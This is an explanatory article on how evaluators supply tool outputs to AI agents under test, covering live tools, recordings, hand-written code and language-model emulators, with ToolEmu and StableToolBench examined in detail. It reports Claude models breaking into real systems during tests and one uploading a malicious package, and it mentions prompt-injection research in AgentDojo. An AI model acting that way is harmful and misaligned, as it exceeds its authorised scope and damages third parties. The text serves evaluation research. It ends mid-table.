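# Emulating tool outputs with a language model in agent evaluations

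## Where do tool outputs come from when an AI agent is tested?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, send an email, move money or run code. Companies, researchers and government institutes test whether agents finish their tasks and whether they do harm in the process. Testing a chatbot takes a question and a way to grade the answer, but testing an agent also requires something to reply when the agent calls a tool. The real tool could reply, but few evaluators want their tests to make real bank transfers, so many use a stand-in. This may be a stored reply, a piece of code, or a second language model that makes up the reply.

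### The agent loop

An agent and its tools take turns. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developers' guide from the company behind the Claude models, describes the loop roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a task and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a schema, which specifies the arguments it accepts.
2. The model writes a tool call, consisting of a tool's name and its arguments.
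3. Software outside the model carries out the call and sends back the tool output.
4. The model reads the output along with everything that came before it, then makes another call or gives its final answer.

The model being tested receives a tool's schema and output but doesn't run the tool or see its code, so an evaluator can replace that code with anything that returns data in the expected format.

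Each output also becomes part of what the model reads at every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus write this out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They define a trajectory, the full record of a run, as

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where C₁ is the opening instructions and task, G is what the model writes at each step, R is what the tools return, and ⊕ joins the pieces end to end. When the model writes G₃, its input is everything to the left, including R₁ and R₂. In 60,000 runs on software-repair tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of one agent on one task often parted within the first few percent of the text, and that these small differences grew into different strategies.

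Suppose a user tells an agent with access to a bank account to pay this month's rent, £950, to Maria Santos. The agent searches the list of payees for that name. The output shows two people named Maria Santos, with different account numbers and no sign of which one is the landlord. The agent could look through past payments for an earlier transfer of £950. It could ask the user. It could also pick the first name on the list and send the money. (Government institutes included tasks with several recipients of the same name in a nine-language agent test, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report.)

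If the output had shown only one Maria Santos, the agent could not have picked the wrong one, and if one entry had carried the note "landlord", the agent would only have needed to read it. The user's instruction is the same in all three cases, so the difficulty of the test depends entirely on the tool output.

### State, determinism and fidelity

The state is what the tools' world contains at a given moment: here the balance, the payees and the payment history. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, describe a tool as a function on the state:

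(s, a) ↦ (s′, o)

A tool takes the current state s and the agent's call a, and produces a new state s′ and an output o. If an account holds £2,000 and the agent pays £950, the new state has a balance of £1,050 and one more entry in the history, and the output is a confirmation. The evaluator can also grade the agent by checking the state, which is more reliable than the agent's own report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

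A tool is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same call in the same state. Its output can still change when the state does. For example, a balance lookup should return £2,000 before a £950 payment and £1,050 after it. A stand-in for the tool that returned £2,000 both times would be consistent, but its second output would be wrong.

Fidelity is how closely a stand-in's outputs and state changes match those of the real tool. It is separate from determinism. A function that returns "done" for every call is deterministic but has almost no fidelity, while a real exchange-rate service may return different rates a minute apart.

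### Five ways to supply the output

The first option is to use the live tool, in this case the real bank. The evaluator opens an account, funds it, registers two payees named Maria Santos and restores everything after each run. The agent can do whatever the bank permits, including things the evaluator didn't anticipate, such as setting up a standing order. However, a payment to the wrong Maria moves real money. A second run will not get the same replies unless the evaluator has put back the £950 paid in the first, and even read-only tools return different results over time.

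Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced the setup work in *LiveMCPBench* by packaging 527 real tools for reuse. They started with 5,588 server configurations, each offering a set of tools, and removed those that needed access keys or were poorly implemented, which left 70 servers. This kind of filter excludes services such as bank accounts. Many of the tasks also depend on changing information such as news and weather, so they used a language model to grade the agent's work (a judge model) instead of a fixed answer key.

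An evaluator can make the calls to the live service once, store the outputs and replay them in later tests. A search for "Maria Santos" then returns the same two people every time. But if the agent searches for "M. Santos" and nobody recorded that call, there is no output to replay. *Firefly* (2026), a system for building tool-call tasks from real services, returns the stored output when a call is identical to a recorded one. If the call differs only in a minor detail, such as the file format, a language model adapts the closest recordings. Any other call gets an error. Of the replies that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real outputs.

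When an agent makes a call that has no recording, *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning, has a language model write a reply modelled on the eight most similar recorded calls. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so the benchmark's description goes too far in calling the evaluation deterministic as long as the models involved stay the same. Recordings also handle state poorly. A recorded bank balance of £2,000 will still come back after the rent is paid, unless the evaluator has also recorded the bank's later reply.

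A hand-written tool is code that imitates a real tool without its real effects. For the rent task, that means writing a payee search, a payment history, a payment function and the data behind them. Yao and colleagues designed the database layouts, tools and rules of *τ-bench* by hand, and used a language model to help fill the databases. Their retail shop has 15 tools, 500 users and 1,000 orders. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote an online bank with 11 tools for *AgentDojo*, their study of malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. They avoided simulating the environment with a model partly because the same instructions might fool the simulator.

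Such code gives the same reply to the same call in the same state on every run. The agent can do only what the code provides for. It cannot look up the landlord's account number in an old email if nobody wrote an email tool, and in *τ-bench*, a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error message. Agents still use the tools they have in unexpected ways. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a test in the successor to *τ-bench*. The result was better for the customer, but the test marked it as a failure.

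More realistic settings take more writing. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, contains customer records, transaction histories, agreements, policies and correspondence. Evidence can be spread over several systems, so an agent cannot tell from a balance alone whether the money is available for a particular use.

An evaluator can emulate a tool without writing code for it. The evaluator describes the tool, and a language model, called the emulator, writes its outputs during the test. If the agent searches for payees by postcode, the emulator can produce a believable list even if nobody planned for that search. But if the test depends on there being two payees named Maria, the evaluator has to include this in the emulator's instructions, or the list may contain one Maria or three. The outputs also have to be consistent, so if the agent then checks past payments, the history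 must fit the payees already listed. The names, account numbers or order of the list may change on a second run.

*Environment simulation for evaluations* describes a simulator in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a software library for building agents. The simulator intercepts each tool call. If the evaluator hasn't listed the tool, it runs for real. Otherwise the simulator returns the fixed reply the evaluator has set or, if there is none, has a language model write one. The model works out which tools depend on each other and keeps a store of what the agent has created, so that a request for an order that never existed gets a "not found" error. The evaluator can also supply a database snapshot, which for the rent task would include the two payees. A random seed makes the occasional injected errors repeatable, but the language model's replies can still vary.

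The last method also uses a language model, but only before the test, to write the tool's code. During the test, only the code runs. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* for personal applications such as Slack and Instagram. They ran valid calls on the real services through test accounts, then had a model generate faulty ones with wrong data types, missing fields, out-of-range values or contradictory arguments. A model used the recorded replies to write a Python program for each tool, including its error messages. Like a tool in *τ-bench*, each program takes a state and a call and returns a new state and a reply.

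Other projects do not imitate a real service. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), a "builder" model without internet access invents an application's database layout and then writes the functions that act on it. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 such environments for training agents. An evaluator could quickly get a toy bank this way, but fidelity would have little meaning because there would be no real bank to compare it with. The finished code returns the same replies when run again, unless it uses a clock or random numbers. It is as limited as hand-written code when the agent does something unforeseen. Any mistake the model made in the code is present in every run, so repeating the test will not reveal it.

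The sources of tool outputs differ in how many tools and calls they cover, how repeatable and realistic the outputs are, and how much work they require. A language model can emulate almost any call to almost any tool from a description, but *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) calls this approach unreliable and prone to making things up and losing track of state. Code that simulates a tool gives exactly repeatable outputs, but someone has to write the code or at least check it. Live tools give real outputs, but they require logins, cost money to run, and expose the evaluator to the real consequences of the agent's actions.

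Most safety tests of AI agents use controlled settings. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 tests and found that 34 used isolated "sandboxed" tools, four ran real tools in sealed containers, one used live systems and one used an emulator. The sandboxed group includes both real and synthetic tools, so the count does not measure how many evaluators wrote tools by hand.

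### Three sources of randomness in a score

The same agent may pass the rent test on one run and fail it on another. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of the difference: the agent's language model, the outside services the agent calls, and the scoring.

The agent varies between runs because a language model chooses each next piece of text partly by chance. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation by having six models each attempt 19 tasks ten times. The ten tools were deterministic, so any variation had to come from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, consistency across repeated runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. When two runs differed, the first difference fell within the first two steps 60% of the time. Argument consistency was lower for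 vague requests (0.52) than for clearly specified tasks (0.72). A request to pay "Maria Santos" when there are two people with that name is vague in this sense, so some variation is likely even if the bank tools are deterministic.

Results can still vary between runs when evaluators set a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points between runs in some configurations at this setting, and they point to rounding and the way servers batch requests.

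Tool outputs can vary between runs of the same test because a live service changes or an emulator words its reply differently. Deterministic code doesn't add this variation, though a simulated user still can. The tools in *τ-bench* are deterministic, but a language model plays the customer and phrases things differently each time. In the rent test, if the agent asks which Maria to pay and a model answers, that answer may vary too.

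Scoring adds no noise if a program compares the final state with the expected one, but a judge model may give different verdicts on the same trajectory. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, isolates this effect by judging the same finished trajectories three times. The success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points for the two models tested. Repeating the whole run, with a fresh agent and simulated user, gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for other runs of the same two model families. Three repetitions give only rough estimates, and neither kind of noise changed the models' ranking, but the judge's share of the noise was clearly not negligible.

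An evaluator can test the tools separately from the agent by sending them the same list of calls several times from the same starting state and comparing the replies. If the user has two contacts named Maria, a hand-written simulation of the bank will return both every time, but a language model emulating the bank may leave one out. An agent that asked the user which Maria to pay in the first run will then pay without asking in the second, although the agent itself hasn't changed.

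## How does a language model stand in for a tool, and what does that make possible?

An emulator works from a prompt, which the test software fills in each time the agent calls a tool. *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025), which describes a dataset for training agents, includes a very short prompt with slots for the tool's description and the call. The model must reply in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, or return an error message if the call is invalid.

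That prompt has no slot for earlier calls. If an agent pays £950 and then checks the balance, the emulator has to write the balance with no record of the payment, so the figure may be wrong. Longer prompts exist largely to prevent this kind of mistake.

### One call, step by step

In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) published the full prompts for an emulator they built at Apple. They used it to produce training data, but an emulator in a test can work the same way. In one example, a user asks an agent to remove every item costing more than $20 from the cart in a food delivery app. Neither the app nor the cart exists, so when the agent asks to see the cart, the emulator makes up five items, including a ribeye at $28.99 and a salmon at $24.50, and a total of $126.00.

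The agent then calls the removal tool for the ribeye. Each call goes through these steps:

1. Code checks the arguments against the tool's schema. It looks for unknown or missing arguments, wrong types, values outside the permitted range and malformed email addresses. If it finds a fault, it returns an error without involving the language model, so the same faulty call always gets the same error.
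2. Code assembles the prompt. This contains the user's task and contact details, a fixed date and time, the earlier calls to this app with the emulator's replies, the new call, and the tool's documentation, including the format of a successful reply.
3. The emulator writes a reply.
4. Code checks the format. The reply must match either the documented format or a standard error object with a single message.
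5. If the call only reads data, a judge model checks the content, using the same information and rules as the emulator. Calls that change something skip this step, because the reply is usually a short acknowledgement and the extra check would double the cost.
6. If the reply fails a check, the emulator gets it back with a list of the faults and tries again. After a set number of failures, the run ends.

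When the agent removes the ribeye, the emulator confirms the removal and gives a new total of $94.54. After the agent also removes the salmon, the total is $67.96, and viewing the cart again shows the three remaining items with the same total. Tax is 8.5% of the subtotal at both the start and the end. No program calculated these figures, and the emulator had only its own earlier replies to work from. One published example does not show how often the emulator gets the sums right.

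The prompt also contains six groups of rules. Personal data must fit the user's profile, and deleted items must stay deleted. Counts and totals must follow from earlier calls, identifiers must be unique, and past events must be dated before the present. Only about 30–50% of the items in a list should be relevant to the user's task.

The rule about lists is needed because the emulator, unlike a real tool, has the task in its input. If the task is to pay a landlord named Maria Santos, an emulated bank might return only one person with that name, and the test would no longer check whether the agent can choose the right one. Lee and colleagues give the example of a search for a song, which should also return songs of the same name by other artists.

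In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give their emulator even more information by including what the user ultimately wants, which may be more specific than the request the agent received. This helps the emulator write relevant replies, but also makes it easier for it to give the answer away.

### Errors and state

Emulators differ in how they handle malformed calls. Under the prompt in *EnvACE* (2026), a system for training agents, the emulator first checks that the tool is on the list and then that the arguments fit the schema, with a fixed error code for each failure. It writes a result only after these checks. Because a language model does the checking, which Lee and colleagues leave to code, it could let a bad call through. The checking instructions in *Gecko* (2026), another simulation system, also forbid error messages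 that suggest the correct value. The agent learns which argument is wrong and why, but has to work out the correction itself.

A well-formed call is harder to handle when the thing it refers to may not exist. Suppose an agent makes up an order number, 7731, and asks a shop's system for that order. A real shop would reply that there is no such order. Lee and colleagues have the emulator return an error if the call clearly conflicts with earlier calls, but at the start of a run there are no earlier calls, so the emulator may well invent the order. *Gecko*'s rules go further and favour supplying data over a "not found" error when an agent looks something up. The simulator in ADK is stricter and returns that error.

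If an agent invents an order number, a lenient emulator can accept it and hide the mistake that the test should catch. A strict emulator may reject a valid order that the customer placed before the test began, unless the evaluator has given it a record of that order.

Evaluators can spare the emulator some guesswork by writing down the current state of the task. *SynthTools* (2025), a system for generating artificial tools, gives the emulator this state as "metadata". An emulated flight-booking tool then issues a ticket number if the metadata shows a free seat in the right class, and otherwise reports that none is available.

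*Tool Simulation*, a testing guide for the agent-building library Strands Agents, explains how an evaluator can describe the starting state in ordinary language, for instance a room at 68°F with the heating off. Several tools can share this state. If the agent turns up the heating, the emulator's input includes that call when it generates the next reading from the room sensor.

The earlier calls also serve as a record of the state, but prompt length is limited. By default, the Strands library keeps the latest 20 calls for each shared state and drops older ones. In the rent task, an emulator could lose the list of payees it made up at the beginning. The description of the starting state stays in every prompt, so the two payees should be listed there. Lee and colleagues shorten the prompt by including only calls to the same app. When their emulator writes the contents of an email inbox, its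 prompt doesn't include a payment the agent has just made in a banking app, so it may leave out the confirmation email.

### ToolEmu

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced emulation to safety testing in 2023 with ToolEmu. They used GPT-4 to emulate 311 tools in 36 toolkits and wrote 144 test cases. According to Li and colleagues, the work took about 15 minutes with emulation and about 8 hours with a real sandbox.

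In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran ToolEmu on 12 models. The toolkits they list include the payment service Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a patient records system, a smart lock, traffic control and emergency dispatch. Few evaluators could get permission to try an untested agent on a city's real traffic lights. The test cases cover nine kinds of risk, including financial loss, data loss, privacy breaches and physical harm.

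The users in ToolEmu mean no harm, but their instructions leave something out. In an example from Bonagiri and colleagues, the user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the wallet address saved in a note titled "Crypto Addresses", but the note contains two addresses. An agent with the standard instructions sends everything to the first one. An agent that has permission to quit notices the ambiguity but goes ahead. An agent that is required to quit in doubtful situations stops and asks the user which address to use.

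An ordinary emulator might well have written a note with one address. ToolEmu therefore also has an adversarial emulator, which steers the state towards situations where the agent is likely to fail. It bases its replies on notes that come with each test case and that the agent doesn't see. These notes set out what the instruction leaves open, what could go wrong and which actions would be risky.

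*SafeAgent* (2025), which uses both an ordinary and an adversarial emulator to find risky behaviour, writes the difference as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

ordinary: oₜ = M(u, τₜ₋₁, aₜ)

adversarial: oₜ = M′(u, τₜ₋₁, aₜ, r)

Here u is the user's instruction, τₜ₋₁ is the trajectory so far, aₜ is the agent's latest call and oₜ is the reply. M and M′ are the two emulators, which have different prompts. The adversarial one also receives r, a description of the risks in the task. If the agent opens a file called manuscript.txt, the ordinary emulator might write a few paragraphs of a manuscript, while the adversarial one has instructions to include something like confidential data, which the agent then has to handle properly.

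An adversarial emulator finds failures in fewer runs, which is useful if failures are rare. But the failure rate measured this way is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, where most notes titled "Crypto Addresses" may contain just one address.

A judge model grades the runs. In the version Bonagiri and colleagues used, the safety score ranges from 0, for an action likely to cause severe harm, to 3, for almost no chance of harm. The judge also receives the hidden notes, which describe what to look for. A separate score measures how helpful the agent was.

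In the original 2023 study, even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. In a 2025 study by Bonagiri and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest safety score under standard instructions, at 1.78, and Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 when it was told to quit if in doubt. Newer models have since replaced both, so even these scores are out of date. The 2025 study used a different emulator and judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, so its results are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

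### What the 68.8% means

Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged were real risks. They might reject a flagged failure because the emulator wrote something a real tool would never return, or because the judge model rated a harmless action as dangerous, and the percentage doesn't separate these two problems.

Li and colleagues call the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate, which is a mistake. A false positive rate is the share of all *safe* runs that a test wrongly flags. The 31.2% is a share of all *flagged* failures, which statisticians call a false discovery rate:

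false positive rate = wrongly flagged runs ÷ all safe runs

false discovery rate = wrongly flagged runs ÷ all flagged runs

Suppose the test flags 250 of 1,000 runs and 31.2% of the flags are wrong, which makes 78 false alarms and 172 real failures. If the 750 unflagged runs were all safe, there were 828 safe runs in total, and the false positive rate is 78 ÷ 828, or 9.4%. If the test had flagged 500 runs under the same assumptions, the rate would be 156 ÷ 656, or 23.8%.

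So the 68.8% is a rough guide to how far to trust a failure that ToolEmu flags, at least for the agents and the emulator of 2023. It doesn't measure how often ToolEmu wrongly flags a safe agent, or how many real failures it misses.

### What emulation makes possible

The most obvious advantage of emulation is that it can cover many tools. Lee and colleagues started with the names of twelve domains, such as finance and travel, and used language models to design 65 apps with 1,062 tools. The emulator could then answer calls to all of them. By comparison, AppWorld, a test with working apps and databases, has 457 tools in nine apps. Tang and colleagues' emulator needs even less to work from, little more than a tool's name and arguments.

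Emulation can also require little computing power. Tang and colleagues used an open model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to emulate the tools and the user and to grade the results, and they ran it on four graphics processors. But the emulator has to generate each reply from scratch, and checks and retries add more model calls, so longer tests need more computing power.

An emulator can reply to calls that nobody foresaw and stand in for tools that do not exist yet. Strands Agents recommends emulation for tools that are still in development or unavailable in the test environment. It also suggests keeping private data out of a test by giving the emulator summary statistics from a sales database, such as averages and ranges. The emulator then makes up replies that fit those statistics without seeing any actual sales.

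Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to arrange with real tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends testing agents with emulated services before giving them access to real ones. The evaluator can then see whether an agent would delete records or transfer money, and which step led to the mistake.

Tang and colleagues argue that emulated tool replies needn't be true. If an agent asks for the weather in Seattle, whether it is really raining there matters less than whether the agent chose the right tool, gave the right city and date, and reported the result correctly. This is persuasive for weather reports, but they were writing about training. To test whether an agent handles a bank's error messages properly, an evaluator needs messages that a bank might actually send.

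Finally, emulated tools have no contact with the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. In one, the model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. If the upload had been emulated, the model would have received text confirming it, but no package would have been published.

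### Emulation in agent toolkits

Several widely used libraries for building agents now include an emulator, so developers no longer need to build one themselves. These libraries differ in which tools they emulate by default, and this difference matters for safety.

LangChain has a component that replaces tools with a language model during testing. It emulates every tool unless the developer lists specific ones, and an empty list means it emulates none. In the Strands library, the developer registers each tool for simulation. The tool can be an empty function with a name, a description and a list of arguments, because the simulator never runs its code. The developer can also specify a format for the reply, which the library enforces.

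By contrast, the simulator in ADK runs any unlisted tool for real. This is convenient for an agent with one expensive tool and ten harmless ones, but the test is safe only if every dangerous tool is on the list. If a developer lists the payee search but forgets the payment function, the agent's payment calls will try to send real money to made-up people.

The fixed replies in ADK can depend on a call's arguments. For example, a payment tool can return "Payment declined" whenever the agent tries to pay a particular person, while the emulator handles all other payments. The developer can delay a fixed reply by up to 120 seconds to imitate a slow service. The developer can also give the emulator records of earlier runs as examples to follow. Google still labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

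### Tasks that need more than an emulator

Emulation is a poor choice when the task depends on actually running code. An agent fixing a bug changes the program and runs its tests. An emulator would have to predict the test results by reading the code, and if it guesses wrong, the agent may abandon a correct fix or stop with a broken one. The emulator is still predicting results even if its prompt describes it as a computer that "can execute any arbitrary function, and operate without errors", as the prompt in the *ToolMind Technical Report* does.

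ToolEmu includes an emulated command line, which is enough for some tests. To test whether an agent would delete a folder without asking, the emulator only has to invent a believable list of folders and confirm the deletion. Emulation isn't enough to test whether a script works, because that requires running the script.

The same is true of many security tests. Li and colleagues note that an emulator has no mechanism for enforcing safety rules. An emulated file system has no real permissions, so evaluators cannot use it to test whether an agent can get around them. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were trying to break into computers to retrieve a secret piece of text, and the evaluators could not have learned from an emulator whether an attack would work. For such tests, evaluators need real machines and a reliable way to keep them off the internet.

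*LITMUS* (2026), which tests agents in real operating systems, argues that ToolEmu and similar tests measure whether an agent calls a harmful tool, not whether harm follows. The criticism also covers *AgentDojo*, which has hand-written tools, so it applies to stand-ins in general. How much it matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to judge the agent's decisions, trying to send someone's savings to the wrong account is a serious mistake even if the account is imaginary.

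Emulation also makes it harder to grade an agent by checking the final state. Lee and colleagues' emulator has no database, so they had a judge model read each trajectory three times and accepted the majority verdict. In the rent task, an evaluator using this kind of emulator could not look up which Maria Santos had received the £950. A judge would have to infer it from the agent's calls and the emulator's replies.

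## Why do emulated outputs vary, and can they be made repeatable?

A hand-written tool works out its output from the current state and the agent's call. An emulator's output depends on other things:

hand-written tool: o = f(s, a)

emulator: o = Mᵥ(p, r, b)

Here s is the state, a is the call and o is the output. For the emulator, p is the full prompt, r is the random choices made while generating the output, b is the other requests the server is handling at the same time, and v is the model version. The state doesn't appear in the second line because the emulator gets information about it only through the prompt. Any of p, r, b and v can change between two runs of the same test.

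### Random choices

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose a model emulating a bank is about to state how many payees match the name Maria Santos. It gives "two" a score of 2 and "one" a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "two" 73% of the time and "one" 27% of the time. In the runs where it writes "one", the agent never faces the choice the test is about. At a temperature of 0.1, it writes "two" 99.995% of the time. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

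A low temperature makes the emulator repeat its highest-scoring answer, whether or not that answer suits the test. If the two scores were swapped, nearly every run would have a single Maria. A fixed random seed also repeats the choices, but only if the scores stay the same between runs, which they don't on most servers.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,230 + 4 = 1,234 to 1,230. Adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

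*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces varying outputs mainly to changes in how many requests a server processes together. Servers group requests into batches to save time, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor splits up long sums. A request sent at a busy time can therefore get slightly different scores from the same request sent at a quiet time. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one comes first, and everything after that token may change too. A common explanation, that the processor does many sums at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong. The same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, even on a graphics processor.

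To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

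This result comes from a single prompt, but it suggests that short tool outputs are more likely to be repeatable than long ones. An emulated payment confirmation of 20 tokens may well come out the same every time, while a long list of transactions has many more places where it can differ between runs.

The remedy is to make the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. In a separate speed test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the change, 55 seconds with it, and 42 seconds after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running open models, adopted the same approach.

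The hardware and software still have to stay the same for outputs to be repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors can also change a model's answers at temperature zero, especially for models that reason at length before answering. An evaluator who rents the emulator from a company usually can't control its hardware or software.

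### Model updates

Kutschka and Geiger (2026) warn in *Notation Matters*, a study of data formats for agents, that companies selling access to a model can change the model, its hidden instructions and its moderation rules without notice. If an evaluator repeats a test six months later using the same model name, the emulator may be a different model, and there may be no way to get the old one back.

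Even an open model can behave differently across providers. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents notice outdated memories, lists differences in how providers run a model as one reason the same prompt gets different answers.

### The wording of earlier steps

Many emulators include the earlier calls and replies in their prompt so that, for example, a balance falls after a payment. The agent's behaviour therefore affects the prompt. Suppose one agent searches the payees for "Santos" and then for "Maria Santos", while another searches for "Maria Santos" straight away. Searching changes nothing in the bank, so a hand-written tool would return the same list to both agents for "Maria Santos". The emulator has a different prompt in each case, so it may return different lists even if it always gives the same output for the same prompt.

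Randomness in the agent's actions can make the emulated tool outputs vary. A slightly different argument early on can change the contents of an emulated bank, which changes what the agent does next. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes why inconsistent outputs are a problem in training. The agent attempts the same task many times and learns from which actions led to success. If the same call in the same state gets different replies, an action may look good in one attempt and bad in the next.

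### StableToolBench

The main attempt to make emulated outputs repeatable, *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), builds on ToolBench, a 2023 test that uses live tools. In ToolBench, agents call about 16,000 APIs on an online marketplace. Each API is a single function of a tool, such as reading from a database. *StableToolBench* repeated some of the original experiments months later and found lower scores. On one group of tasks, the pass rate of a model called ToolLLaMA had fallen from 57% to 34%.

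Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 16,464 calls to ToolBench's APIs to see how many still worked, and only 44.4% succeeded. That figure understates the services' reliability, because 4,247 of the failures came from errors in ToolBench's own copies of the documentation, which Guo and colleagues corrected. Without those calls, about 60% succeeded, which is still a poor basis for a test meant to give the same results a year later.

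They put a server between the agent and the APIs. It handles each call as follows:

1. It looks in a cache, a store of earlier calls and their replies. If it finds a call with the same category, tool, API and arguments, it returns the stored reply.
2. If not, it calls the live API.
3. If the live API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply, using the API's documentation and up to five stored examples of real calls to the same API.
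4. It stores the new reply, whether real or emulated, for next time.

Once a reply is in the cache, temperature, server load and model updates no longer affect the result of that call. Earlier steps don't affect it either, because neither the cache nor the emulator's prompt includes them. For the same reason, the server can't keep track of state. Like any set of recordings, it returns the old bank balance after a payment. This is acceptable for a weather forecast, but not for testing whether an agent handles money correctly.

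The contents of the cache also depend on the order in which agents are tested, because the first agent to make a call fixes the reply for all later agents that make that same call. Two laboratories that start with the same cache but test their agents in a different order may end up with different replies.

### The outage experiment

Guo and colleagues first made 10%, 20% or 50% of the working tools return an error message, with no emulator to replace them, and the agents' scores fell sharply. They then repeated the experiment with their server, which sent calls for the disabled tools to the emulator.

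The test covered four models, each run as two agents: one that takes one step after another, and one that can backtrack and try a different call. None of the eight agents scored more than 1.9 percentage points higher or lower with half of the tools disabled than with all of them working. An evaluator can therefore lose many live tools without a large change in scores.

The result doesn't show that the emulated replies were correct. The emulator's instructions were to leave the error field empty and give replies with "practical content", so a disabled tool always appeared to work. The judge model that graded the agents could not compare those replies with what the real tool would have returned.

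The experiment's scores may also be noisier than its published error bars indicate. GPT-4 Turbo with backtracking scored 73.2% with all tools working, 76.7% with a tenth of them disabled and 74.2% with half disabled. Disabling tools shouldn't help an agent, so the 3.5-point rise is probably chance, but the error bars for the first two scores are only about ±1 point.

Guo and colleagues' error bars are too small because they ran each agent once and graded the results three times. The bars show how much the judge's verdicts varied, but leave out variation in the agent's behaviour and the emulator's replies, which someone repeating the test would encounter. Repeated grading also can't reveal mistakes the judge makes consistently. In a sample of 50 answers, the judge agreed with human reviewers 74% of the time.

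### Changing the emulator

Guo and colleagues knew that GPT-4 Turbo might change even under the same version number, so they tried two versions of the emulator at two temperatures. The table shows the task pass rates, in percent, for four of the eight agents.

| Agent | Nov 2023 emulator, T = 1 | Nov 2023 emulator, T = 0.1 | Jan 2024 emulator, T = 1 | Jan 2024 emulator, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
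| GPT-4 Turbo, backtracking | 73.2 | 76.2 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), backtracking | 69.7 | 70.3 | 71.4 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (Nov 2023), backtracking | 69.9 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no backtracking | 60.8 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 64.0 |

The top agent's score ranges over 4.1 points across the four emulator settings, although the agent stays the same. GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5 with one setting and lower with the other three. Guo and colleagues considered these changes acceptable and within the variance of the grading. That is hard to accept for the top agent, because its highest and lowest scores differ by twice the sum of their error bars. Some of the movement may come from the agents' own randomness. Guo and colleagues would have needed to run each agent several times with each emulator to separate that randomness from the emulator's effect.

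A new emulator may also shift every score in the same direction. At a temperature of 1, all eight agents scored higher with the newer version, by an average of 1.9 points. At 0.1, the average gain was 0.5 points, and two agents scored lower. A shift like this may leave the ranking unchanged, but it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

Updating the judge can have a larger effect. In these experiments from February 2024, GPT-4 Turbo with backtracking beat the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 by 73.2% to 68.1%. A later version of GPT-4 Turbo graded the main results in May, and there the same agent lost to GPT-3.5 by 60.6% to 63.0%. The agents may also have been rerun in between, so the judge may not explain the whole change.

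### How often the cache has an answer

The cache only helps if it contains the call. The next table shows the percentage of calls found in the cache at three stages of its growth. Earlier runs of the first two agents had helped fill it.

| Agent | Starting cache | Cache with 91.6% of final entries | Final cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), no backtracking | 11.7 | 36.2 | 96.7 |
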